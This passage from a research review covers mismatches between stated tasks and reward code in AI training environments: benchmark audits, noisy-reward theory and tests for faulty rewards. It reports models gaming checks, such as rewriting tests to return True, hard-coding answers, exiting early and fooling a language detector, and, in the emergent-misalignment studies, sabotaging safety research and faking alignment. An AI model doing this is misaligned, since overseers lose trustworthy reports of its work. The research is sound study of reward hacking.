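Most measurements come from software repair. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, the stated task is an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature in an open-source project. The agent submits a patch, a set of changes to the project's code, without seeing the tests that will grade it. The reference solution is the patch that the project's developers adopted, and the verifier runs the tests that came with that patch. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers screened for unclear issues and unfair tests.

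Mismatches in both directions remain after this kind of screening. Estimates of their frequency range from under 1 percent to over 50 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in method.

### Wrong patches that pass

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often tests accept incorrect work. The paper defines an exploit as a patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference patch, and calls a task hackable if an attacker finds one. Hackability in this sense depends on the task and the attacker, whereas Skalse and colleagues define it by comparing two reward functions over a set of policies.

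The attacker is a language model that receives the issue, the tests a fix should satisfy, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. It proposes up to three patches that pass the tests without solving the issue.

An attacker's patch may pass because it fixes the bug, so Rajan compares each passing patch with the reference in two stages. The first removes patches whose changed lines match the reference's apart from spacing and comments. In the second, another model writes a probe, a short program that runs the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and labels the inputs that the issue describes. If the results differ from the reference's on any input, the patch counts as an exploit.

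With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified had a passing patch. On three of them, the only passing patches were copies of the reference fix, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4 percent. An earlier version of the paper lacked this check and reported 28.6 percent. A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found many more exploits:

| Attacker | Tasks with any difference from the reference | Tasks with a difference on a case the issue describes |
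|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 without the reference excerpt, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Many of the exploits worked only for the particular names or values in the tests.

The right-hand column is closer to a mismatch between text and code. A reference patch often settles details that the issue leaves open, so a patch that differs only on those details may be a valid alternative. The last row is closer to ordinary training, where the agent doesn't see the reference. Without the excerpt, 28 of the attacker's 91 passing patches were the reference fix, compared with 6 of 141 when it had the excerpt. Fixing the bug is sometimes the shortest way to pass the tests, though the model may also have memorized some of these public fixes.

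The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so none of these percentages describes SWE-bench Verified as a whole.

### Wrong fixes in training data

To find out what the tests had actually rewarded, and not just what an attacker could get past them, Rajan examined the 5,016 recorded attempts that SWE-smith's developers had used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, and then released. The developers had kept only attempts whose patches passed the tests.

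Rajan excluded patches identical to the reference and probed one attempt per task in 12 projects. Of the 873 attempts with a usable result, 530 behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 169 (19.4 percent) did so on a case the issue describes.

Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the 169. It judged 60 of them (6.9 percent of the 873) to be wrong fixes and 91 to be harmless, differing only in matters such as ordering or formatting. It could not decide on the other 18. In 15 of the harmless cases, the rewarded patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. The reference is therefore an imperfect substitute for the stated task, though every step of the audit relies on it.

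No person labelled any of these cases. A second model, which did not see the first verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 fixes marked wrong in the first review and marked 32 others wrong. The rate of wrong fixes is 6.4 percent if both reviews must agree and 10.5 percent if either is enough. The same family of models wrote the probes and all the reviews, so they may share blind spots. The 12 projects were not a random sample.

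The same approach gave 5.4 percent for attempts from R2E-Gym, another training set, and 2.3 percent for a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, where the review was stricter.

### Repairs that reject correct work

Tests added to fix a lenient verifier can themselves be wrong and reject correct solutions. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the exploits and ran each test on the reference patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 percent) failed on the reference patch, so adding any of those 65 to the verifier would have withheld reward from a known correct solution. Rajan rechecked six of these failures and found ordinary programming mistakes in the tests, such as a wrong import or a check that expected the opposite of a function's documented behaviour.

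A language model was a poor judge of whether these tests worked. It approved 92 of them across four versions of the repair process. Running the tests showed whether the model was right in 61 of those cases, and it was wrong in 30: 14 tests failed on the reference, and 16 accepted both the reference and the exploit. In the version that relied on the model's judgment alone, 7 of 8 hackable tasks were judged repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

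Repair worked much better when running the tests decided the outcome. Rajan identified 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's data and, for 290 of them, produced a test that the reference solution passes and the wrong fix fails. These tests could still reject other correct solutions, because the reference is the only correct solution each test has to accept.

### Correct work that fails

An audit that starts from passing patches can't find correct patches that failed. For those, someone has to examine the failures.

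In the JSON report task from Shen and colleagues, the tests checked for names and values that the task description didn't state. The reference solution used the same names and values, so only failed attempts revealed the problem. All five attempts failed with identical errors, and most passed every other test.

Shen and colleagues had a separate model, which had no memory of creating the task, review the instruction, the tests and the logs of the failed attempts and decide whether the task was too hard or badly designed. They discarded 94 tasks as a result, about 2 percent of the collection. The true share of tasks with hidden requirements is probably higher, because the model reviewed only tasks on which every attempt had failed. If one attempt had guessed the field names in the JSON task correctly, that task would not have been reviewed.

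A much larger figure comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests enforced a particular implementation. One task asked for a diagram tool to read type annotations, but the tests imported a new function by a name that the issue did not mention. A correct patch that used another name failed immediately.
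- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked extra functionality. One developer patch had fixed three separate problems in a mathematical function. The task described only one of them, and the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tests should be most common among such tasks. The 59.4 percent is 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the full benchmark if none of the other 362 tasks is flawed.

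Verifiers written by language models also tend to err in this direction, as VerifierBench's low acceptance rates for valid solutions showed.

### One benchmark, several audits

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks and added written requirements. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, confirmed 200 of them, and a separate review by engineers confirmed 249.

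The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The agents named this as the problem in 4.1 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers named it as the main problem in 9.4 percent. The remaining defects were overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions, which mostly cause correct work to fail. They accounted for roughly 23 percent of tasks in the agents' review and 25 percent in the engineers'.

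*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of the same benchmark in which 23 engineers spent 404 hours and the team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. For 247 of those 480 tasks, the main defect was in the grading scripts or the computing environment, so the total is not a mismatch rate. In 156 tasks, the tests required something the instruction omitted or contradicted, and in 34 the tests were insufficient.

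VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a comparison by Datacurve, which created the competing benchmark DeepSWE. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had a language model judge whether the agents' patches were correct.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines only attempts that have passed. For each one, a language model looks for requirements the patch may violate and writes tests for them. TestJack keeps a test only if the reference passes it, and a second model checks that the task requires the tested behaviour. An attempt that fails any remaining test counts as wrong.

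| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro | Percentages are of | Correct work rejected | Wrong work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent review | All tasks | about 23% | 4.1% |
| OpenAI, engineers | All tasks | about 25% | 9.4% |
| Dan and colleagues | All tasks | 21% | 5% |
| Datacurve, reported by VentureBeat | Sampled attempts | 24% | 8.5% |
| Yao and colleagues | Passing attempts | Not measured | 29.2% |

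Every audit that counted both kinds of error found more tests that reject correct work than tests that accept wrong work. This may be partly because undeserved passes look like success and go unnoticed, while a strong agent's failure gives people a reason to inspect the task.

The revised benchmark supports this suspicion. Dan and colleagues removed 33 tasks for insufficient tests and repaired one. When Rajan later attacked 100 of the 642 tasks in the revised version, 23 still accepted an exploit. A reviewer reading the tests can miss a gap that an attacker finds by trying to exploit the tests.

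### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The percentages in these audits have different denominators. Rajan's 22.4 percent is a share of tasks, and the 6.9 percent is a share of rewarded attempts that differed from the reference. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of correct attempts that it rejects.

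A verifier's false-positive rate can differ widely from the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong, because that share also depends on how often the agent is correct. Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct attempts and 10 percent of wrong ones, so its false-positive rate is 10 percent for any agent. If a weak agent gets 200 of 1,000 attempts right, the verifier accepts 180 correct attempts and 80 wrong ones, and 31 percent of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If a stronger agent gets 800 right, the verifier accepts 720 correct attempts and 20 wrong ones, and the share falls to 3 percent.

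The false-positive rate also changes with the agent. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a verifier without access to reference answers that rejected 68 percent of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17 percent from a stronger one. The verifier also rejected 49.0 percent of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 percent for the easiest quarter. Nearly all published rates come from fixed collections of outputs, whereas an agent in training keeps changing what it submits. According to the review, audits may understate how often a trained agent finds exploitable errors, but nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

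Auditors also disagree about what counts as wrong, so their estimates for DeepSWE vary widely. Its tests were written specifically to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from existing projects. In Datacurve's own comparison, they accepted wrong work 0.3 percent of the time and rejected correct work 1.1 percent of the time. Yao and colleagues judged 43.5 percent of 2,848 passing attempts to be wrong, but Rajan confirmed only 12 of 1,344, or 0.9 percent.

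Rajan's intermediate results help explain the gap. Of the 1,344 patches, 542 differed from the reference on a requirement stated in the instruction. That is 40 percent, close to TestJack's rate. Two models independently labeled the same 47 of these patches wrong. A stricter review of the 47 confirmed 12, called 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. The 12 confirmed patches are 0.9 percent of the total, which Rajan describes as a lower bound. The two audits used different attempts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the gap comes less from how often patches behave differently than from how each audit judged which differences matter.

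TestJack's own result also depends on the procedure. A version that reuses a test written for one attempt on all other attempts at the same task rejected 64.0 percent of the passing DeepSWE attempts. The full version rejected only about half of those same attempts. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to instructions that leave it unclear whether a behaviour is required.

### Outside coding

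Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested two benchmarks for agents that use everyday apps and business software. Abrich edited correct runs by leaving out work, changing a value, or adding an unrequested change. The verifiers accepted no run in which the edit made the requested work wrong, but they did accept unrequested changes. In AppWorld, an agent could send a coworker the same payment request twice and still pass. WorkArena's verifier, when called once after a form was submitted, accepted all 36 runs that had filled in an extra field.

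These counts show a kind of mismatch that is easy to overlook, in which the agent completes the task and also does something else. They do not measure how common the problem is, because Abrich designed the edits after reading the verifiers' code.

Error rates can be low when the result is easy to check. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a language model wrote programs to check proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. An audit of the programs' decisions failed to confirm 2 of 101 acceptances and 2 of 76 rejections. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that checking and repairing synthetic website environments reduced the share of tasks wrongly marked as feasible from 12.4 to 2.3 percent.

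There is far less data on game-like environments. *Octax* (2025), a collection of simple arcade games from an early home-computer platform, includes one small test. GPT-4o-mini read the machine-level code of 21 games and wrote one function to extract the score and another to detect the end of the game. Its score function matched the human-written version in 12 games, but its ending function matched in only 4. The model often checked for only one ending condition when a game could end in several ways.

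These numbers measure agreement with existing code, not with a stated task, and a function that differs from the human version may still work. The researchers chose the model for its low price, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

None of these audits measures how often reward code mistakenly adds tiers together or awards them on every step. A pass-or-fail audit could miss such errors. In the running example, the cumulative code still gives the highest reward for delivering the package, so an audit that checked only for that would find nothing wrong. The closest figure comes from Booth and colleagues, who found that 53 percent of participants specified rewards that led to a worse policy, but that result comes from a single toy grid world.

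## What does training on a mismatched reward do to the agent?

A verifier's error rate is measured on the agent's current attempts, but training changes those attempts because the agent repeats whatever earned reward. One verifier may therefore only slow learning, while another with the same error rate leads the agent to abandon the task.

### Random errors

*Checking the Checkers* sets out a simple model for pass-or-fail rewards. Let r\* be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and let r̃ be the reward the verifier gives. Write ρ⁺ for the verifier's false-positive rate and ρ⁻ for its false-negative rate. If errors depend on nothing except whether the attempt is correct, the average reward is

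E[r̃ | r\*] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r\*.

If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong attempts (ρ⁺ = 0.1) and rejects 20% of correct ones (ρ⁻ = 0.2), a wrong attempt earns 0.1 on average and a correct one earns 0.8. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so the constant 0.1 cancels and only the gap of 0.7 matters. With a perfect verifier the gap would be 1, so the factor J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is the share of the learning signal that remains despite the errors. GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the exact factor but not its sign.

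Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, their equation for GRPO is

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive while p lies between 0 and 1, so J alone decides the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is above 0 and take over if it is below 0. At exactly 0, nothing systematic happens. A J of 0.7 slows learning but leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect verifier. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially flipped rewards, learning switched to unlearning at J = 0, as predicted.

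Real training runs stop before the equation reaches its limit, so noise can also lower the final score. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Rad and colleagues' models scored 20.8 when trained without reward errors. At J = 0.3, they scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The review also cites a model that scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards flipped on 40 percent of questions, and 75.9 percent without flips. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed with 30 percent flipped, where J is 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning.

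### Errors the agent can repeat

The calculation of J assumes that the error rates are constant. This assumption is wrong for systematic errors, which depend on some property of the attempt that the agent can learn to produce or avoid.

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and any answer that contains a certain word. The model answers correctly 20 percent of the time, and 1 percent of its wrong answers contain the word. Then ρ⁺ is 0.01 and J is 0.99, which looks almost perfect. But a wrong answer with the word earns as much as a correct one, so training reinforces it just as strongly. Once every wrong answer contains the word, ρ⁺ is 1 and J is 0. All attempts then earn the same reward, so GRPO gets no learning signal.

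The errors in the running example are of this kind. The faulty exit test gives too much reward every time the agent waits on the exit tile, and per-step tiers do the same when it waits at the open door, so more training data cannot average out these errors.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors on sums of long decimal numbers, where they could compute the true accuracy. They trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20 percent to about 90 percent.

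Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. Learning continued even when the verifier rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. An agent can't always find such a workaround. In the JSON report task, all five attempts failed on names the task hadn't stated, so training on them would have taught the agent nothing.

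Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were close but wrong, accuracy stalled, and by about step 50 nearly every wrong answer passed. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when the verifier accepted any answer containing a chosen word, final accuracy was 64.3 percent for "Certainly" and 0.6 percent for "python", compared with 85.6 percent with a perfect verifier.

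The models had learned to answer differently with each trigger word. "Certainly" introduced mostly correct working, but with "python" the model wrote a program for the sum and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the answers containing the trigger are under a correct verifier. In further runs with three-word triggers, common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while common ones with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear.

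The initial error rate was a poor predictor of harm. Accepting close answers on only one side of the true value did more harm than accepting them on both sides, although it initially accepted fewer wrong answers. Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step largely rescued the runs that had stalled, but preventing the collapse required one on every second step.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

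Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced the errors they studied, while Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of Python problems. Rajan had shown that the tests in coding environments accept some wrong patches, but had not shown what training against such tests does to a model.

Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on 250 problems, five times with each of two rewards. One reward used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang fixed the main comparison and its success criterion before collecting the data. After 400 steps, Zhang tested both versions on 292 other problems, using the larger kind of test suite for both.

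The models trained on the larger suite scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained on the original tests. The upper confidence bound on the difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, with almost no visible effect on skill.

About 15 percent of the rewarded attempts failed the larger test suite. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these failures and found that at least 47.6 percent were wrong programs. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or invalid inputs, so the experiment compared two imperfect rewards.

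The share of false positives did not grow during training. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and sampling 16 answers per problem before training predicted fairly well where false positives would occur. When correct and wrong programs in the same group both passed, they earned the same reward, which gave the wrong ones no advantage under GRPO. Zhang repeated the 400-step experiment with two other small models and then ran both for 800 steps. The share still showed no sign of growth, although for one model the 800-step test was too weak to rule it out.

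The small difference is only weak evidence that a bad reward does little harm, because neither version improved much in training. Both gained less than 3 points on the MBPP problems and less than 2 on the others, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a substantial part of the gain.

### Errors that help

Some errors do no harm even in theory, and some speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied this in a simplified setting with one prompt and a fixed set of possible outputs. If the outputs have nothing in common, training pushes each output y up or down at a rate of

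π(y) × [r(y) − V],

where π(y) is its current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the current average reward.

Suppose the agent in the running example delivers the package in 1 percent of episodes, stops at the open door in 30 percent, and earns nothing in the rest. The average reward is 0.16. The push towards delivering is 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084, while the push towards stopping at the door is 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102, about 12 times as strong. Training therefore concentrates on the door first, even though the reward code is correct. If the code wrongly gave nothing for the door, the push towards delivering would be 0.0099 and the push towards the door would be slightly negative.

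Shang and colleagues proved that a mediocre output can cause an arbitrarily long delay if the best output is rare enough at the start. In that case, mistakenly removing the reward for the mediocre output helps. Other errors have little effect. If runs that achieve nothing receive a reward of 0.05, they are still below the average of 0.16, so training continues to discourage them. Errors on outputs the agent almost never produces also have little effect.

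Skalse and colleagues instead asked whether two rewards rank policies in the same order. A reward error can slow learning without changing that order, or change the order and still help.

The door example omits the overlap between the two tasks. An agent has to open the door before it can deliver, so practice at opening it also helps with delivery. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre output need not hinder training when it resembles the best one.

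They also tested partial credit on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had to satisfy two writing constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier, giving a reward of 0.5 for each could teach the model only the easy one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both taught it both. When the two were about equally hard, either reward tended to work. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' case for partial credit, because a model can learn from a reward for complete success only if it occasionally succeeds.

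### Learning to edit the tests

In Khalifa, Khan and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* (2026), the agent has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. The reward code gives a reward if the test passes. A separate check, which the agent never sees, records whether the expression solves the original problem.

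Two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly with reinforcement learning. The other six improved at the arithmetic, even though the same loophole was available to them.

The researchers then added a common preparatory step, training the models to imitate a stronger one before reinforcement learning. They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being asked. The models still almost never cheated after imitating this data, but cheating emerged during reinforcement learning, usually within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating in 96 percent of its attempts, and its real success rate fell, but Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated.

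The imitated data also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test to return "True", while a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat without imitation changed the target number.

The behaviour carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues showed the models some of the tests and had another model look for solutions that hard-coded the expected answers. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the hard-coded share rose from 4 to 41 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models could not have copied hard-coding directly from the training environment, where cheating meant editing files.

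Removing the cheats from the imitation data prevented nearly all later cheating and gave the highest real success rate, about 78 percent. Penalizing detected cheating also worked without destroying performance. Instructions not to edit the tests reduced cheating but badly hurt the model's arithmetic, and the stricter wording drove its real success rate to zero.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

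In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught models about some reward hacks, such as ending the program before any test ran, through either the prompt or synthetic documents. They then trained the models on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. Models that learned to hack also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations.

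*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's attempt to reproduce the result with openly available models. The institute trained four models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems with the same kinds of loopholes. When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to use them under most settings, despite an instruction not to. When the models knew about the hacks only from documents, only the two Olmo models learned to use them.

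The broader misbehaviour was much less consistent. In one test, the model works at a trading firm and can expand its role by fabricating evidence against a colleague. One Olmo model did this in 65 percent of trials, but it misbehaved in only 2.5 to 5.5 percent of trials on three other tests. The 120-billion-parameter model showed hardly any increase in misbehaviour when the prompt described the hacks. Golechha and colleagues suggest that larger models or more varied hacks might produce a stronger effect. They also used a stricter judge, because the original criteria had counted confused answers from weaker models as misaligned.

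Anthropic found that the spread largely disappeared when the training prompt said that hacking was acceptable. This method, called inoculation prompting, changes the stated task to allow the hacking that the code already rewards. The model still learns to hack, but doing so no longer violates its instructions.

Golechha and colleagues did not clearly reproduce this benefit, and in two of their tests, models trained with such prompts showed the most misalignment. But they tried each prompt in only one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. They also penalized the model for moving away from its starting state, and later runs suggested that this penalty reduces misalignment anyway.

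A newer experiment did reproduce it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The model could pass by exiting early or hard-coding the expected answers. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack. With inoculation prompts, misalignment averaged over five runs stayed close to that of models that never hacked.

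Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same message beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke more favourably of hacking, but after reinforcement learning it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

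### Why some errors matter so much more

These experiments differ in error rate, model size and length of training, but none of those differences explains the results well:

| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Training | What earns undeserved reward | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 1–1.5 billion | 400–800 steps | Different wrong programs on different problems | Little or no loss of skill |
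| Egashira and colleagues, "python" | 1.7 and 7 billion | Up to 500 steps | One word, on every problem | Accuracy near zero |
| Khalifa and colleagues | 3–8 billion | Cheating often within 100 steps | Editing the files, on every problem | Up to 96 percent cheating |
| Jose and Stastny | 70 billion | 24 steps | Exiting early, on every problem | Nearly all attempts hack; wider misbehaviour |

A higher initial error rate did not go with greater harm in these studies. About 15 percent of the rewarded attempts in Zhang's experiment were false positives from the start, whereas Khalifa and colleagues' models almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began. Small models are also vulnerable, since the "python" reward ruined one about the same size as Zhang's. The large effects did not require unusually long runs, although a step does not represent the same amount of training in every study.

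The last two columns suggest a better explanation, which is whether the same trick works across problems. In Zhang's experiment, a wrong program that passed one problem's tests was useless on the next. The model did not settle on one answer even on the problem types that gave the most reward to wrong programs. The largest source of false positives produced 55 confirmed wrong programs, all different. In the other experiments, one trick worked on every problem, so every problem reinforced it. *Checking the Checkers* reaches a similar conclusion from 58 studies, though most of them trained Qwen models on mathematics.

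The experiments also measured different harms. Zhang tested coding skill and did not test whether the model would misbehave elsewhere, so that result does not contradict Anthropic's. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts, and rewarding those may teach a model something different from rewarding it for disabling a test.

Exploiting faulty tiers, endings and early rewards is closer to the tricks that work everywhere. A simulated world usually uses one reward function for all its episodes, so an agent that learns to wait at the open door can collect reward for it every time. In a collection of thousands of separately written tasks, a careless check in one task can reward mistakes only in that task, but a flaw in a shared grading script affects them all.

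## Which tests catch a mismatch by running the environment?

We can test reward code by working out from the stated task what score certain actions should get, running those actions in the environment, and comparing the code's score with ours. This finds a mismatch only if we choose a run that triggers it.

### Four runs of the running example

The table shows four runs for each of three bugs from earlier sections: tiers that give reward on every step, a time limit that the code checks before delivery, and a delivery test that doesn't check for the package. In every run except the one that only waits, the agent gets the key at step 3 and opens the door at step 7. Each cell gives the undiscounted return, in bold where it differs from the return the text specifies.

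| Run | Score in the text | Per-step tiers | Time limit checked first | Exit reward without the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for 20 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1.0** |
| Deliver at step 14 | 1.0 | **5.3** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver at step 20 | 1.0 | **8.3** | **0.5** | 1.0 |
| Open the door, then return to the exit without the package | 0.5 | **7.8** | 0.5 | **1.0** |

In the do-nothing test, the agent only waits. The tester doesn't need a solution to the task, only the score that inaction should earn, which is usually zero. The test finds the exit bug because the agent starts on the exit; from any other tile, waiting would earn 0 and the bug would go unnoticed. When the correct outcome is an unchanged database, as in the τ-bench refusals that a silent agent passed, the final state is the same whether the agent refuses or stays silent, so the tester has to decide that silence should fail.

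Delivering at step 14 replays the reference solution. This check relies on the solution being correct and on the expected score coming from the task text. If a tester instead runs the code once and saves 5.3 as the expected result, the test will pass with the bug present and fail once it is fixed. A test that requires only a score of at least 1.0 would also miss the bug. Replay follows a single path, so it misses the other two bugs as well.

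Only a delivery at step 20, the boundary case, reveals that the checks are in the wrong order. A tester can look for other boundaries in the wording of the task. For "within 20 steps", the tester can try a delivery on step 20 and an attempt that would need one more step, which should earn 0.5. For "once", the tester can try a run that opens the door twice. This method misses boundaries that the tester doesn't notice in the text.

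The run that returns without the package is a deliberately wrong solution. It would expose the faulty exit test even if the agent started elsewhere, but someone has to think of that failure first.

A fifth test checks for totals over the maximum. The text allows at most 1.0, so any higher total is an error, whatever the agent did. The test can therefore monitor every training episode and needs no separate run. It flags the totals of 5.3, 7.8 and 8.3, but it misses rewards that are too low, or too high but still within the limit. For example, an agent that gets the key at step 17 and then waits earns 0.8 from per-step tiers, four times what the text allows for this behavior, and the test doesn't flag it.

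Waiting and delivering at step 20 would have been enough to find these three bugs, but a tester doesn't know the bugs in advance. Even all four runs might not reveal a variable that `reset` fails to clear, because that error appears only when one episode follows another without restarting the program.

### Replay as an entry requirement

Many pipelines admit a synthetic task only if its own reference solution passes. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite an existing task's instruction, files, reference solution, tests and computing environment together. The new task enters training only if its solution earns a reward of 1 under its tests. Getting 100 accepted tasks required building between 194 and 210 task directories, depending on the method for generating tasks. Running the reference solution removes many broken tasks, but it can't find an assumption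 that the solution and the tests share, such as the unstated field names in the JSON report task.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a family of language models, adds a comparison with the unsolved state. Before the reference patch is applied, tests of the missing behaviour must fail and tests of existing behaviour must pass. After the patch, both kinds must pass. The check before the patch works like a do-nothing test. Xiaomi also requires the same results in eight reruns to screen out tests whose results change by chance. A test that wrongly fails 5 percent of the time would still pass all eight reruns 66 percent of the time.

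If a task has no reference solution, a program can search for one. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* does this for 6,842 tasks on 500 websites generated by language models. Each task has an instruction and a success condition in code. The search tries action sequences up to a fixed length, and the task counts as feasible if any of them meets the condition. Of the original tasks, 48.6 percent were feasible. The others had defects such as missing buttons, unreachable forms or incomplete workflows.

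The researchers then combined fixed rules with four language-model checkers, which looked for problems in page structure, content, consistency between pages, and feasibility. A repair program fixed the most urgent defects first and rechecked the affected parts. Within three rounds, 90.7 percent of tasks were feasible, and this eventually rose to 94.8 percent. With the fixed rules alone, 53.2 percent were feasible.

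These checks also improved training. The researchers trained a small policy, with fewer than 10 million parameters, and tested it on generated websites it had not seen. After training with the full method, the policy succeeded on 58.7 percent of tasks, averaged over three runs. Without the feasibility checker, 75.6 percent of tasks were feasible and the policy's success rate fell to 38.5 percent. Keeping the checks but removing the reward for progress reduced the success rate to 42.6 percent.

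Feasibility shows that the code can give a reward, but not that it rewards completing the stated task. The running example with the exit bug is feasible because waiting for one step satisfies the code.

### Comparing a weak model with a strong one

Another kind of test checks whether better agents earn more reward. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a pipeline that turns a short theme, such as a dream with strange rooms, into a playable environment. A language model first expands the theme into a description of the goals, rules and reward conditions, then converts that description into a structured file of state variables, actions, reward events and ending conditions. Coding agents write the program from this file and repair it until basic tests pass or their budget runs out.

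In the first of three checks, an agent plays briefly to see whether the environment crashes or hangs. The pipeline then generates levels and checks properties such as whether the goal is reachable. Finally, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 both play the environment. If the weaker model consistently earns more reward, Zhang and colleagues treat the reward as close to random and discard the environment. Of 100 themes, 90 passed the first check, 87 of those passed the second, and 65 passed all three. The model comparison therefore removed more environments than the other two checks combined.

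A wrong reward can pass this comparison because the comparison tests only the order of two scores. Suppose the running example uses per-step tiers. The stronger model delivers the package at step 14 and earns 5.3. The weaker one gets the key at step 10, opens the door at step 16 and runs out of time, which earns 6 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.7. The stronger model scores higher, so the environment passes, even though waiting at the door from step 7 would earn 7.8. The comparison would flag the environment only if the weaker model consistently earned more by taking longer, for example by opening the door early and then getting stuck or delivering late. Cumulative tiers would pass in either case, since they rank outcomes in the right order.

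The check also samples behaviour from models that have not trained on the reward. Two models that try to follow the instructions may never produce the behaviour that training would later reinforce.

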